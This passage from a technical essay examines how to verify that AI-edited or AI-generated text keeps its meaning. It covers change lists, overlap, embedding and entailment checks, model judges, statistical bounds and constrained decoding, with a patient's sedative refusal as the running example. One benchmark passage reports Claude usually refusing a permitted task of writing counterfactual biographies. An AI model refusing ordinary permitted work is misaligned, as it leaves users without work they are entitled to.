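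An instruction to preserve the original reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of correct repairs, but about two thirds of the unnecessary editing remained. Models over-correct prose in a similar way. According to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), models given a plain request to fix grammar routinely make changes for fluency along with the necessary corrections.

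### Returning a list of changes

A firmer safeguard is to stop the model from writing out the document at all. It returns a list of changes, each with a passage to replace and the new wording, and an ordinary program applies them. Suppose a draft consists of three passages, a, b and c, and the model proposes replacing b with b′:

a b c → a b′ c

The program copies a and c from the original, so the model cannot alter them. If b does not occur exactly once in the draft, the program should reject the change instead of choosing where to apply it. These rules guarantee that the wording outside the listed passages stays the same in every output. None of the experiments above tested such a restriction.

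The writer can then review the list as tracked changes, with deletions struck through and insertions marked. A program can also produce tracked changes from a complete rewrite by comparing it with the original. Reviewing tracked changes is safer in both cases than relying on a model's own summary of its edits, which could describe the reversed premise as a grammar correction. But a complete rewrite may produce so many marks that the writer accepts them all without reading them.

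A model's edit can change the meaning of text it leaves untouched. If a patient's draft reads "I refuse the sedative. My decision is final" and the model changes "refuse" to "accept", the second sentence keeps its wording but now commits the patient to the opposite decision.

The listed changes need checking as well. A program could flag any change that adds or removes "not", "unless", "perhaps" or a number. In the essay about self-driving cars, it would have caught the missing "perhaps", but not the reversed premise, where "not" stayed in place and the nouns around it were swapped. A stricter program could allow only punctuation changes, spelling corrections and other forms of the same word. That would have blocked the reversal, but it would also stop the model from supplying a missing word. It would still let "if my sister agrees" become "if my sister agreed".

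The writer has to catch the remaining changes, but may soon stop reading closely if most reviews turn up nothing serious. In DELEGATE-52, about 14 per cent of GPT 5.4's runs had a large loss in the first round trip. If reviews followed the same pattern, a writer would find no loss that large in roughly six out of seven. An editing tool could help by letting the writer accept routine corrections together and asking for separate approval of any change to a condition, an amount, or who does what.

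## How can anyone check that the output matches the input?

Tracked changes show where an edit altered the wording, but someone still has to decide whether the meaning stayed the same. Programs can make part of that decision. If the patient types the whole sentence, "Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees," and the device rephrases it, the input contains the full message, so a good check should detect whether the rephrasing changed it.

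### Counting shared words

The simplest checks count words. ROUGE-1, a standard measure of this kind, takes two texts and counts the words they have in common. Dividing that number by the length of the output gives precision (P), and dividing it by the length of the input gives recall (R). The score combines the two:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. The table applies both measures to five possible rephrasings.

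| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Same message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not give me the sedative if my sister agrees. | 0.90 | 0.78 | No |
| Give me the sedative unless my sister agrees. | 0.89 | 0.88 | No |
| Do give me the sedative unless my sister does not agree. | 0.86 | 0.63 | No |
| Do not give me the sedative. | 0.75 | 0.71 | No |
| I refuse the sedative unless my sister consents. | 0.56 | 0.50 | Yes |

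The only faithful sentence scores lowest on both measures because "refuse" and "consents" do not occur in the input. Swapping who does what may not lower the score at all. If "The nurse should call my sister" becomes "My sister should call the nurse", ROUGE-1 still gives a perfect score because both sentences contain the same six words.

### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings handle synonyms better. A program turns the input and the output into lists of numbers, u and v, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

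cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. "Agrees" and "consents" have similar embeddings, so a faithful rephrasing no longer lowers the score much. But a sentence and its negation also tend to have similar embeddings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and a simple negation. With all nine embedding models tested on this example, the negation scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

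The headline is an extreme case. Over a larger set of sentences, close paraphrases scored higher than negations about 77 per cent of the time, but when the paraphrase was looser, the negation scored higher about half the time. Cao reduced the problem by giving more weight to the numbers that best separate negations from paraphrases. A developer would need further examples to do the same for "if" and "unless".

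*Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation* (Huidrom, 2025) compared 25 automatic measures with people's ratings of whether short texts correctly represented the data behind them. An embedding measure had the highest correlation with the ratings, averaging 0.62 over two sets of 100 texts, while ROUGE-1 averaged 0.36. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even the best measure left about three fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained.

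### Looking for data fields

When the input is a table or a form, a program can search the text for each field. The slot error rate is the number of missing, wrong or added fields divided by the number of fields in the input. Suppose the patient's message is a form that lists a sedative as the drug, refusal as the decision, and the sister's agreement as the exception. A script that searches for "sedative", "not" and "sister agrees" finds no errors in "Do not give me the sedative if my sister agrees", even though that sentence reverses the exception. Requiring the word "unless" would catch this mistake, but it would also reject a correct sentence such as "I refuse the sedative without my sister's consent."

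Such scripts work best on wording that their programmers expected. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) reports tests of one script on restaurant descriptions. The script checked whether each text was correct, left something out, added something or did both. It was right for 99.5 per cent of the texts from one generation system, but for only 82 per cent of the texts written by people.

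### Testing entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. Dušek and Kasner used a model that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They ran it in both directions. If the output does not entail one of the input facts, it has left that fact out. If the input facts together do not entail the output, the output has added something.

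In their example, the input described Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output was "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the output entailed the location, but only 0.04 that it entailed that Blue Spice was a pub. It gave a probability of 0.11 that the input entailed the output. The check therefore reported an omission and an addition.

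Entailment holds between statements, so the patient's instruction first has to be rewritten as the statement "I refuse the sedative unless my sister agrees." The table shows the results a perfect entailment model would give.

| Output | Does the output entail the input? | Does the input entail the output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I refuse the sedative without my sister's consent. | Yes | Yes | Pass |
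| I refuse the sedative. | Yes | No | Addition |
| I refuse the sedative if my sister objects. | No | Yes | Omission |
| I refuse the sedative if my sister agrees. | No | No | Both |

The flat refusal counts as an addition even though it is shorter, so a check for omissions alone would miss it. If the patient's sentence also promises to accept the drug once the sister agrees, the flat refusal both adds to the patient's meaning and omits part of it. The third output omits the case in which nobody can reach the sister.

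Actual models make mistakes. On the restaurant descriptions, Dušek and Kasner's check agreed with a handwritten script 91 per cent of the time. On a more varied set of texts, it agreed with people's ratings a little over 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they found that the check was right in 42. Both the check and the script did much worse on text that people had written, where the check's accuracy was 60 per cent. These figures do not measure how well the model handles conditions such as "unless", because each input fact consisted only of a subject, a property and a value.

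### Comparing claim by claim

A long text needs a more detailed verdict than "pass" or "fail". In Precise Information Control (PIC), a task that He and colleagues built around their comparison of claims, the model receives an instruction and a list of claims. It must express either all of the claims (the full version) or a selection of them (the partial version), without adding any. The lists contain no duplicates or contradictions, and they include enough information to carry out the instruction.

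The benchmark has about 1,200 prompts in eight tasks. Six tasks use the full version. Three of these ask for biographies, and three ask for answers to questions from two Reddit forums and from experts. The other two tasks use the partial version. One asks for answers based on long documents, and the other asks for short summaries of BBC news articles. The lists average between 12 and 64 claims, depending on the task.

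GPT-4o mini scores the output by splitting it into claims and judging whether the input supports each one. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that every claim makes sense alone. For full tasks, the score also reflects how many of the input's claims appear in the output, using the same F₁ formula as ROUGE-1. The table shows four of the models He and colleagues tested, all from 2024.

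| Model | Full tasks: average F₁ | Full tasks: flawless outputs | Partial tasks: average precision | Partial tasks: flawless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9% | 90.2 | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4 | 16.3% | 86.2 | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5 | 13.1% | 74.3 | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 3.7% | 73.6 | 36.7% |

GPT-4o got most claims right but still failed on 72 per cent of the full tasks and 32 per cent of the partial ones. Longer lists leave more room for error. About 47 per cent of its answers to the experts' questions, with an average of 13.5 claims each, were flawless, compared with 8 per cent of the biographies, which had about 50 claims each. A small model the researchers trained for the task did about as well as GPT-4o on the full tasks.

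Claude's low average comes largely from one task, in which the claims attribute one famous person's life to another. A typical prompt asks for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the discoverer of quantum mechanics. Claude usually refused and scored 1.0, while GPT-4o scored 74.6. On the other five full tasks, Claude averaged 83.

The measured share of flawless outputs also depends on the checker. With 50 claims in the input and 50 in the output, GPT-4o mini makes about a hundred judgements. If it wrongly rejected one correct claim in 200, about 39 per cent of flawless texts would fail (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Newer models would probably do better on the benchmark, but some of the remaining failures may be the checker's mistakes.

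A perfect score does not make a text usable either. He and colleagues pasted the input claims together, which satisfies PIC completely. Another model rated how well the results followed the instructions and gave them an average of 2 out of 5.

A checker that compares claims as a set can miss the connections between them. "I fainted, and then they stopped the tablets" and "They stopped the tablets, and then I fainted" both contain the claims "I fainted" and "they stopped the tablets". If the checker splits them this way, it finds no difference, although a doctor would draw opposite conclusions about the tablets. Splitting the patient's refusal from its exception causes the same kind of error.

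### Parsing the text back

The strictest check turns the output back into a meaning representation and compares it with the one that the system started from. For the sedative, the original might be:

not agree(sister) → not give(nurse, sedative, patient)

If the device says "if" instead of "unless", the first "not" disappears from the logical form, and a program can detect the difference without judging how similar the sentences look. It can detect swapped roles just as easily, because call(nurse, sister) differs from call(sister, nurse).

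*Structured representations as a lens for meaning*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at Columbia University, uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a text as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. It proposes two ways of evaluating texts by comparing their graphs and examines the errors that earlier methods made when combining sentence graphs into a single document graph.

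The comparison is exact, but the parser may make mistakes. If it parses "unless" as "if", the check will reject a correct sentence or pass a wrong one. When the input is also ordinary text, the parser has to process both the input and the output, and may make the same mistake in each. The check also ignores anything the representation leaves out. AMR does not record tense, so "if my sister agrees" and "if my sister agreed" get the same graph. An ambiguous sentence can also pass when the parser assigns it the intended meaning but the nurse understands it differently.

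The scoring programs that Laban and colleagues wrote for DELEGATE-52 follow the same principle. In an appendix, they tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace these programs by scoring 9,851 recovered documents with word overlap, embeddings and model judges, then comparing each ranking with the one from their own programs.

The best measure was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The researchers then excluded cases in which the two documents differed greatly in length, since any method can spot a document that is half missing. On the harder 47 per cent that remained, the correlation fell to 0.47, which explains about 22 per cent of the variance. The paper's statement that generic measures explain at most 25 per cent of the variance refers to these harder cases. Over the whole sample, GPT 5.4 explains about 40 per cent.

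Word overlap tended to penalise harmless rewording. More dangerously, embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The domain programs are not a perfect standard, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge, so faults in their parsers may explain some of the disagreement.

### How reliable are model judges?

Model judges are popular because they need no templates or parsers and can assess any kind of text. They also do well in some recent tests. In *SimXAI* (2026), which studies systems that explain a program's predictions in conversation, a model judge agreed with people about 90 per cent of the time on whether an answer was faithful to the underlying tool's output. On whether a question depended on earlier conversation, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time in one subject area but 77 per cent in another. *Evaluating the Reliability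 and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that model judges are a viable alternative to people for basic assessments of quality and security, but leaves more complex cases to further research.

If nine answers in ten are faithful, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 90 per cent of the time and catch no errors. For safety, the important figure is therefore the share of unfaithful answers that the judge catches. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews a 2024 benchmark in which model judges often missed errors that researchers had deliberately introduced into good texts, for example by making them less factual. It also cites evidence that judges' verdicts depend on the order and length of the answers.

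Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that each miss 10 per cent of errors will all miss the same error one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they always miss the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, alongside their accuracy, their biases and whether others can audit the scoring. Its eight judges come from only two model families, Qwen and MiniMax. The same problem arises when a device uses one model both to write a sentence and to check it, since a model that confuses "unless" with "if" when writing may well confuse them when checking.

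### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose a hospital tests its device on 300 messages and people find no errors. If the device gets a share p of messages wrong and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest error rate that still gives this result a 5 per cent chance satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.0099, so the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n trials without an error put this upper limit at roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials. A single error among the 300 would raise the hospital's limit to about 1.6 per cent.

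For someone who sends a hundred messages a day, an error rate of 1 per cent means about one wrong message a day. The result also applies only if the 300 messages are a random sample of those the device will handle. Testing 300 variations on a request for water would reveal little about how well the device handles conditional refusals. If developers fix the errors they find and run the same messages again, a result with no errors no longer supports the bound, because they have fitted the device to those messages. The device also needs a new test whenever its language model is updated.

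The calculation also assumes that people notice every error, but it is hard to notice when one word has been substituted for another, such as "if" for "unless". Huidrom had annotators mark errors in the output of 15 generation systems but left out substitutions, because trials had shown that marking them reliably was too demanding.

### Using an imperfect checker

To save time, a developer may have a program check the 300 outputs. If the program catches a share s of errors and flags none of the outputs, the test limits only the rate of errors the program can detect, p × s, to 1 per cent. The true error rate, p, could be as high as 1 per cent divided by s, which is 2 per cent if the program catches half of all errors. If s is unknown, the test puts no limit on p.

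A developer can also build the checker into the device as a filter, so that the device speaks only sentences that pass. Let f be the share of correct sentences that the filter blocks by mistake. The share of spoken sentences that are wrong is then

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the model gets 10 per cent of sentences wrong, and the filter blocks 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones, about 1.2 per cent of the sentences the device speaks are wrong. This is a large improvement, but it is an average over all messages. If the model gets an unusual message wrong 90 per cent of the time, half of the sentences that pass the filter are wrong, so a device that keeps generating until one passes will speak a wrong sentence half the time.

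The filter cannot also test the device's accuracy, because every sentence the device speaks has already passed it. Running the same program again on 300 of those sentences would find no errors even if the device were often wrong. People, or a checker with different weaknesses, have to examine those sentences instead.

### Deleting claims to bound the error rate

Conformal methods, such as Mohri and Hashimoto's way of deleting doubtful claims, can turn an unreliable checker into a valid bound. With n labelled examples and an allowed failure rate α, the developer sorts the cutoffs that the examples need, from the most lenient to the strictest, and uses the one in position

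⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general guarantee for methods of this type. The success rate is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90 and 91 per cent for 99 examples and a failure rate of 10 per cent.

Under the formula, a stricter promise also requires more data. Promising a failure rate of 1 per cent takes at least 99 examples, and promising 0.1 per cent takes at least 999. With fewer, the position lies beyond the end of the list, and the developer can keep the promise only by deleting everything.

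The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the cutoff adjusts to them. If the scores were random, the cutoff would have to be strict enough to delete most claims. With accurate scores, the program can keep most supported claims and delete mainly unsupported ones at the same failure rate. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that the quality of the result depends on how well the program scores the claims and on how many false claims the model makes.

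But the labels have to be right. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), an entailment model may label whether the reference supports a claim. If that model misses changed conditions, the bound covers only the errors the model detects.

Because the bound is an average, the device can meet it while doing badly on one kind of message. Suppose nine messages in ten are simple and one in ten contains a condition. The device could meet its 90 per cent guarantee by succeeding on 95 per cent of the simple messages and 45 per cent of the conditional ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of prompts. A hospital could use it to set a target for conditional messages if it had enough labelled examples of them.

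Deleting claims one at a time can also damage the message that remains. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method for reasoning tasks that keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. This requires knowing which claims depend on which, which may not be possible in practice. For the patient, such a method would delete the exception "the refusal ends if my sister agrees" whenever it deleted the refusal. But it could still delete the exception and keep the refusal, because the refusal does not depend on the exception.

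A speech device could instead ask the patient about a doubtful claim before deleting it.

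## Can decoding rules guarantee the right words in the right order?

Most checks on a finished text make mistakes, but a program can decide without error whether a text contains certain words in a certain order. In constrained decoding, such a program runs while the model is writing and rules out every token that would break the requirement. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, the requirement does not depend on the model following it.

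### An automaton for three words

Suppose the patient's device requires the words "sedative", "unless" and "sister", in that order. The program that checks for them is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one token at a time. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) define a finite automaton by its states, the tokens it can read, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. Three words need only four states, because the automaton only tracks how many of the words it has found, from zero to three.

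| State | Words found so far | Token that leads to the next state | May the text end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "sedative" | No |
| 1 | "sedative" | "unless" | No |
| 2 | "sedative", "unless" | "sister" | No |
| 3 | All three | None | Yes |

Every other token leaves the state unchanged. "Do not give me the sedative unless my sister agrees" ends in state 3, so the automaton accepts it. "My sister said no sedative" ends in state 1, because "sister" came too early to count.

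A working automaton is larger, because tokens are not always whole words. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, note that the model Gemma-2B can write "amazing" as one token or as "ama" followed by "zing". The automaton therefore needs extra states for half-written words. It also has to check where a word ends, or "sisterhood" would count as "sister".

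### Mask, rescale, choose

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) describe the standard method in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*. Before each token, the program looks up the automaton's state and finds every token that could still lead to an acceptable text. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking) and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It then picks a token and updates the state.

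Suppose the model has written "Do not give me the sedative." and assigns these invented probabilities to what comes next: 0.95 to ending the text, 0.03 to "Thank", 0.01 to "Unless" and 0.01 to everything else. The automaton is in state 1, so the text may not end yet. Masking removes the option to end, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.05, gives 0.60 for "Thank", 0.20 for "Unless" and 0.20 for everything else. The text will probably continue with "Thank you", and it cannot end until "unless" and "sister" have appeared.

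### What the guarantee covers

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that if a masked text reaches its end, it satisfies the constraint, because the end-of-text token is available only when the automaton is in an accepting state. This holds for any model and any prompt, so it is a proof for every output, the strongest of the three kinds of guarantee.

The main condition is that the text must finish. A model that repeats "Thank you" can stay in state 1 indefinitely, because "unless" could still come next. Real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens, which may cut the text off before the required words appear.

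Dang and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens. They had Llama 3.1 8B write commands for other software in JSON, a standard data format, with a limit of 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, about 95 per cent of the outputs were valid.

Their remedy is to include the limit in the mask. Let n be the maximum number of tokens, and let βₜ(s) be 1 if the automaton can get from state s to an accepting state in the tokens that remain after step t, and 0 if it cannot. The program fills in these values backwards from the end:

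βₙ(s) = 1 if s is an accepting state

βₜ₋₁(s) = 1 if some token leads from s to a state s′ with βₜ(s′) = 1

The mask then allows a token only if it leads to a state where β is 1. Every output was valid with this rule. Generation took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking.

The deadline guarantees that the words appear, but not that the sentence makes sense. If the patient's device is in state 1 with two tokens left, the mask allows only "unless" and then only "sister", so the message could end "thank you unless sister".

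The limit must also leave room for at least one acceptable text, and no later step, such as a spelling corrector, may change the words. The required order must suit the message too. A patient who enters "sister" before "sedative" may want a sentence with "sedative" first, which a strict rule about order would prevent.

The recipe also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer type, fill in several positions at once. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, show why checking each position separately fails. If the output must be a number, "1." and ".1" are both acceptable, but a model that picks the two characters independently can produce "..". Their method uses the automaton to choose the characters jointly. On one test of software commands, it raised the Dream-7B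 model's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.5 per cent and added less than 5 per cent to the running time.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

A text can satisfy the constraint even though the model would hardly ever have written it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that writes five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 32 possible strings are equally likely. The grammar allows 17 of them, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

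The model has no preference among these 17, so each should appear one time in 17. This is the target distribution. It removes the texts that break the constraint and rescales the rest:

target P(x) = P(x) / Z if x satisfies the constraint, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of all acceptable texts, here 17/32.

Masking gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 are acceptable as the first bit, so the mask removes nothing and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, any 1 would break the grammar, so the remaining bits must all be 0.

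| String | Probability under the model | Target | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The mask checks only whether a token can lead to an acceptable text, not how likely the model is to produce one from there. Without the mask, this model would break the grammar 15 times out of 16 after a first 0.

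The same thing happens in real programming. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who wants to calculate the rank of a matrix using a software library that no longer includes the function "matrix_rank". The model gave that old name a probability of 57 per cent. It gave 19 per cent to the correct new name, "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.2 per cent to "matrix_power", a real function that performs a different calculation. Masking raised the probability of "matrix_power" to 58 per cent. The mask allowed "matrix" because some valid names start that way, but then blocked "rank". That left "power" as the most likely option, so the resulting code calls the wrong function.

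Ordinary words can go wrong in the same way. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The model picks "real" from the unlikely words that remain, then writes "real disaster" where "major success" would have been correct. Enforcing a rule about form can therefore make the meaning worse, and a speech device restricted to an approved vocabulary could fail in this way.

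### The correction

To follow the target distribution, the program has to consider how each token affects the rest of the text. Let h(u) be the probability that the model, writing freely, would turn the beginning u into an acceptable text. The probability that the next token is v and that the whole text turns out acceptable is P(v | u) × h(uv). Dividing by h(u), the probability that the text turns out acceptable at all, gives the corrected probability:

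target P(v | u) = P(v | u) × h(uv) / h(u)

In the five-bit example, h(0) is 1/16, because all four remaining bits have to be 0. A string that starts with 1 is always acceptable, so h(1) is 1. Before the first bit, h is the average of the two, or 17/32. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is therefore

(1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17

The other four zeros are then certain, so 00000 has a probability of 1/17, as it should. The 16 strings that start with 1 share the remaining 16/17 equally. In a longer text, each h in a numerator cancels with the same h in the next denominator, leaving the text's original probability divided by Z.

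Alpay and Senturk identify this as a Doob h-transform, a standard tool in probability theory. They also prove that masking matches the target at a given step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. In their example, the only acceptable texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40 per cent of the time but then rarely goes on to "a". The target therefore gives "ba" a probability of 6.25 per cent, whereas masking gives it 40 per cent.

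Required words cause an especially large distortion. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B write texts of 30 tokens that had to include "amazing". One simple rule lets the model write freely and makes "amazing" the last token if it has not already appeared. Every text then contains the word, but the model used it unprompted in only about 0.23 per cent of its texts, so the rule puts it at the end more than 99 per cent of the time. In the target distribution, the word is spread fairly evenly over all positions.

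Kim and colleagues measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target g and another distribution q, it is

KL(g‖q) = Σ g(x) × ln(g(x) / q(x))

where the sum covers all texts x. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows when q gives too little probability to texts that are common under g. The simple rule scored 6.06. The model with no constraint at all scores about the same (−ln 0.0023 is 6.07), so forcing the word in at the end brought the texts no closer to the target.

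The correction would fix this, but nobody can calculate h exactly for a large language model. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, even requiring a sentence to end with "dog" means adding up the probabilities of all sentences that end that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations.

### Why training alone cannot do it

Developers could instead try to build the correction into the model by training it on acceptable texts. Kim and colleagues show that this cannot provide a guarantee. A language model gives every token v a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

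P(v) = e^(z(v)) / Σ e^(z(w))

where the sum covers all tokens w. Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, training can make a token very rare but never impossible. Any text the model could write before training, it could still write afterwards.

They also prove that some target distributions cannot be produced by any practical model that writes one token at a time. The proof assumes that P is not equal to NP. This widely held conjecture implies that for some problems, checking a proposed solution is fast but no fast method can tell whether a solution exists.

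Suppose a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed answer, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3; not x1 or not x3" and then "1 1 0", which makes x1 and x2 true and x3 false. This answer satisfies both conditions, whereas "0 1 0" breaks the first. A fast program can check any such answer, so we can use the constraint that the answer must be correct. The target distribution then contains only puzzles that have a solution.

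Suppose a second model followed this target exactly. We could then test any puzzle by feeding it to the model token by token and multiplying the probabilities. The product would be above zero if and only if the puzzle had a solution. This would be a fast method for a problem that, under the assumption, has no fast method, so no such model can exist.

The theorem rules out a general solution, but particular constraints may still be solvable. If a speaker fixes only the opening words, the developer can insert them and let the model continue, and the resulting text follows the target distribution exactly. If the required words come in the middle of a text, a mask with a deadline allows all the acceptable texts and no others, but getting their probabilities right is difficult. Kim and colleagues know of no way to do that exactly with a neural model alone.

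### GUARD

The GUARD method combines training with a final check. Developers first train a copy of the model to come close to the target distribution. The copy then writes drafts until one passes the check, and the system outputs that draft. The check provides the guarantee, and training reduces the number of failed drafts.

Let a be the trained copy, A the share of its drafts that pass, and g′ the distribution of the drafts that pass. Filtering divides the probability of each acceptable text by A, so g′(x) = a(x)/A. Substituting this into the definition of KL(g‖g′) and rearranging gives

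KL(g‖a) = KL(g‖g′) − ln A

The first term on the right measures how far the final texts are from the target. The second, −ln A, measures the work wasted on rejected drafts and is zero when every draft passes. Neither can be negative, so bringing the trained copy closer to the target limits both.

The five-bit example shows how wasted work and distortion can trade off. If the original model generates the drafts, 17 out of 32 pass and the final strings follow the target exactly, so the total of 0.63 is all wasted work. If the masked model generates them, every draft passes, but the distortion is 0.47.

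In the test with "amazing", the original model needed about 435 drafts for each acceptable text. After training, it needed about 2.4, with 41.6 per cent of drafts passing, and the divergence from the target was 0.633. Asking the model to use the word also made many more drafts pass, but the texts were less varied and tended to use "amazing" near the beginning.

In a second test, the model had to write happy endings for stories that began badly. A separate program scored how joyful the last sentence was, and a story passed if the score was above 0.98. Training raised the share that passed from 0.5 per cent to 30.6 per cent. When the researchers just asked for a happy ending, the stories turned cheerful too abruptly.

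Training for "amazing" used up to 800,000 sample texts, and the result works only for that word. Such training may be worthwhile for a company that applies the same requirement to millions of letters, but a speech device would need new training for almost every message, because the patient enters different words each time.

### Other ways to approach the target

**Rejection sampling** is the simplest alternative. The original model writes whole texts until one passes. This follows the target exactly, works with any yes-or-no test and takes 1/Z drafts on average. It is practical when the prompt already asks for the words and the model usually includes them. But the overall pass rate can hide requests that need many drafts. If 99 per cent of drafts pass for half of the requests and 1 per cent for the other half, the overall pass rate is 50 per cent, yet the average request takes about 50 drafts.

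**Adaptive rejection sampling** avoids repeating mistakes. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that follows each draft, records every token that would have broken the constraint, and removes the probability of those continuations from later drafts. Suppose the five-bit model writes 00001. The program records that 01, 001, 0001 and 00001 are dead ends, which lowers its estimate of h(0) from 1 to the correct 1/16. From then on, every draft is one of the 17 acceptable strings, each with probability 1/17.

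The method's outputs follow the target distribution exactly. To produce 100 valid descriptions of molecules, it needed 183 drafts on average, compared with 793 for ordinary rejection sampling. For database queries, it needed 1.11 drafts per query, and the queries gave the right result 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent with masking.

Parys and colleagues say that their method struggles when errors become apparent only late in a text. A missing required word is a clear example. After "Do not give me the", almost any token is acceptable because the required words "sedative", "unless" and "sister" could all come later. A draft that ends too early rules out very little, because it shows only that this exact beginning must not end there.

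**Backtracking** changes a draft while the model is still writing it. Li and colleagues' AdapTrack method lowers the probability of earlier tokens when their likely continuations turn out to be blocked. In the matrix example, this correction lowers the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent. The method therefore keeps that start only about 1 per cent of the time and otherwise goes back to try another.

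The method provably preserves the correct relative probabilities of the texts explored so far. On a test made from real code that used renamed functions, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B reached 49.3 per cent accuracy with the method, compared with 35.6 per cent with masking.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** writes several drafts side by side. After each token, it multiplies a draft's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place. It regularly copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the five-bit example, a draft that starts with 0 loses half its weight at each of the next four steps and ends with 1/16, while the others keep a weight of 1. If half of a large number of drafts start with 0, their share of the total weight is

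(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17

This reaches the target only as the number of drafts grows. With a single draft, the method is the same as masking.

**Helper models** are simpler models used to estimate h. Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of internal states and chooses each token according to its current state. Since the future depends only on that state, a program can calculate h exactly for the helper by working backwards from the end of the text. These values guide the language model. The mask still guarantees the constraint, so a poor helper affects only how natural the texts are.

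With the largest helper and four drafts written in parallel, 70.5 per cent of software commands were correct, compared with 69.7 per cent for masking with 16 drafts. Preparing a helper took two to five hours on a single graphics processor, and writing then took three to ten times as long as without a constraint. But the same helper works with any automaton. Dang and colleagues also tested the method on sentences that had to include three to five given words, where it needed fewer drafts than masking to reach the same quality.

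**Learned corrections** are faster. Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, uses information that grammar-checking software already tracks, such as which brackets are open. The model first writes 1,000 texts freely. A small program then learns to predict whether a text will turn out valid from the grammar's current state and the next token. This prediction is an estimate of h. Fitting the program takes at most five minutes.

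The simplest full version of SHIM came closer to the target than masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars for a formal language. It took 2.5 seconds per text, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, an earlier method that corrects itself as it generates. It also beat masking on three of four database queries. The correction is approximate because it treats two beginnings alike if they leave the grammar in the same state, even when the model would continue them differently. It also must be refitted for each grammar.

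| Method | Does it follow the target? | Main cost | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | Very little | Rules that a program can check token by token |
| Rejection sampling | Exactly | Many drafts if few pass | Any yes-or-no test |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | Exactly | Fewer drafts, if errors show early | Mainly rules that a program can check token by token |
| GUARD | Approximately | Training for each requirement, then a few drafts | Any yes-or-no test |
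| Sequential Monte Carlo | Only with very many drafts | Several drafts at once | Rules that a program can check token by token |
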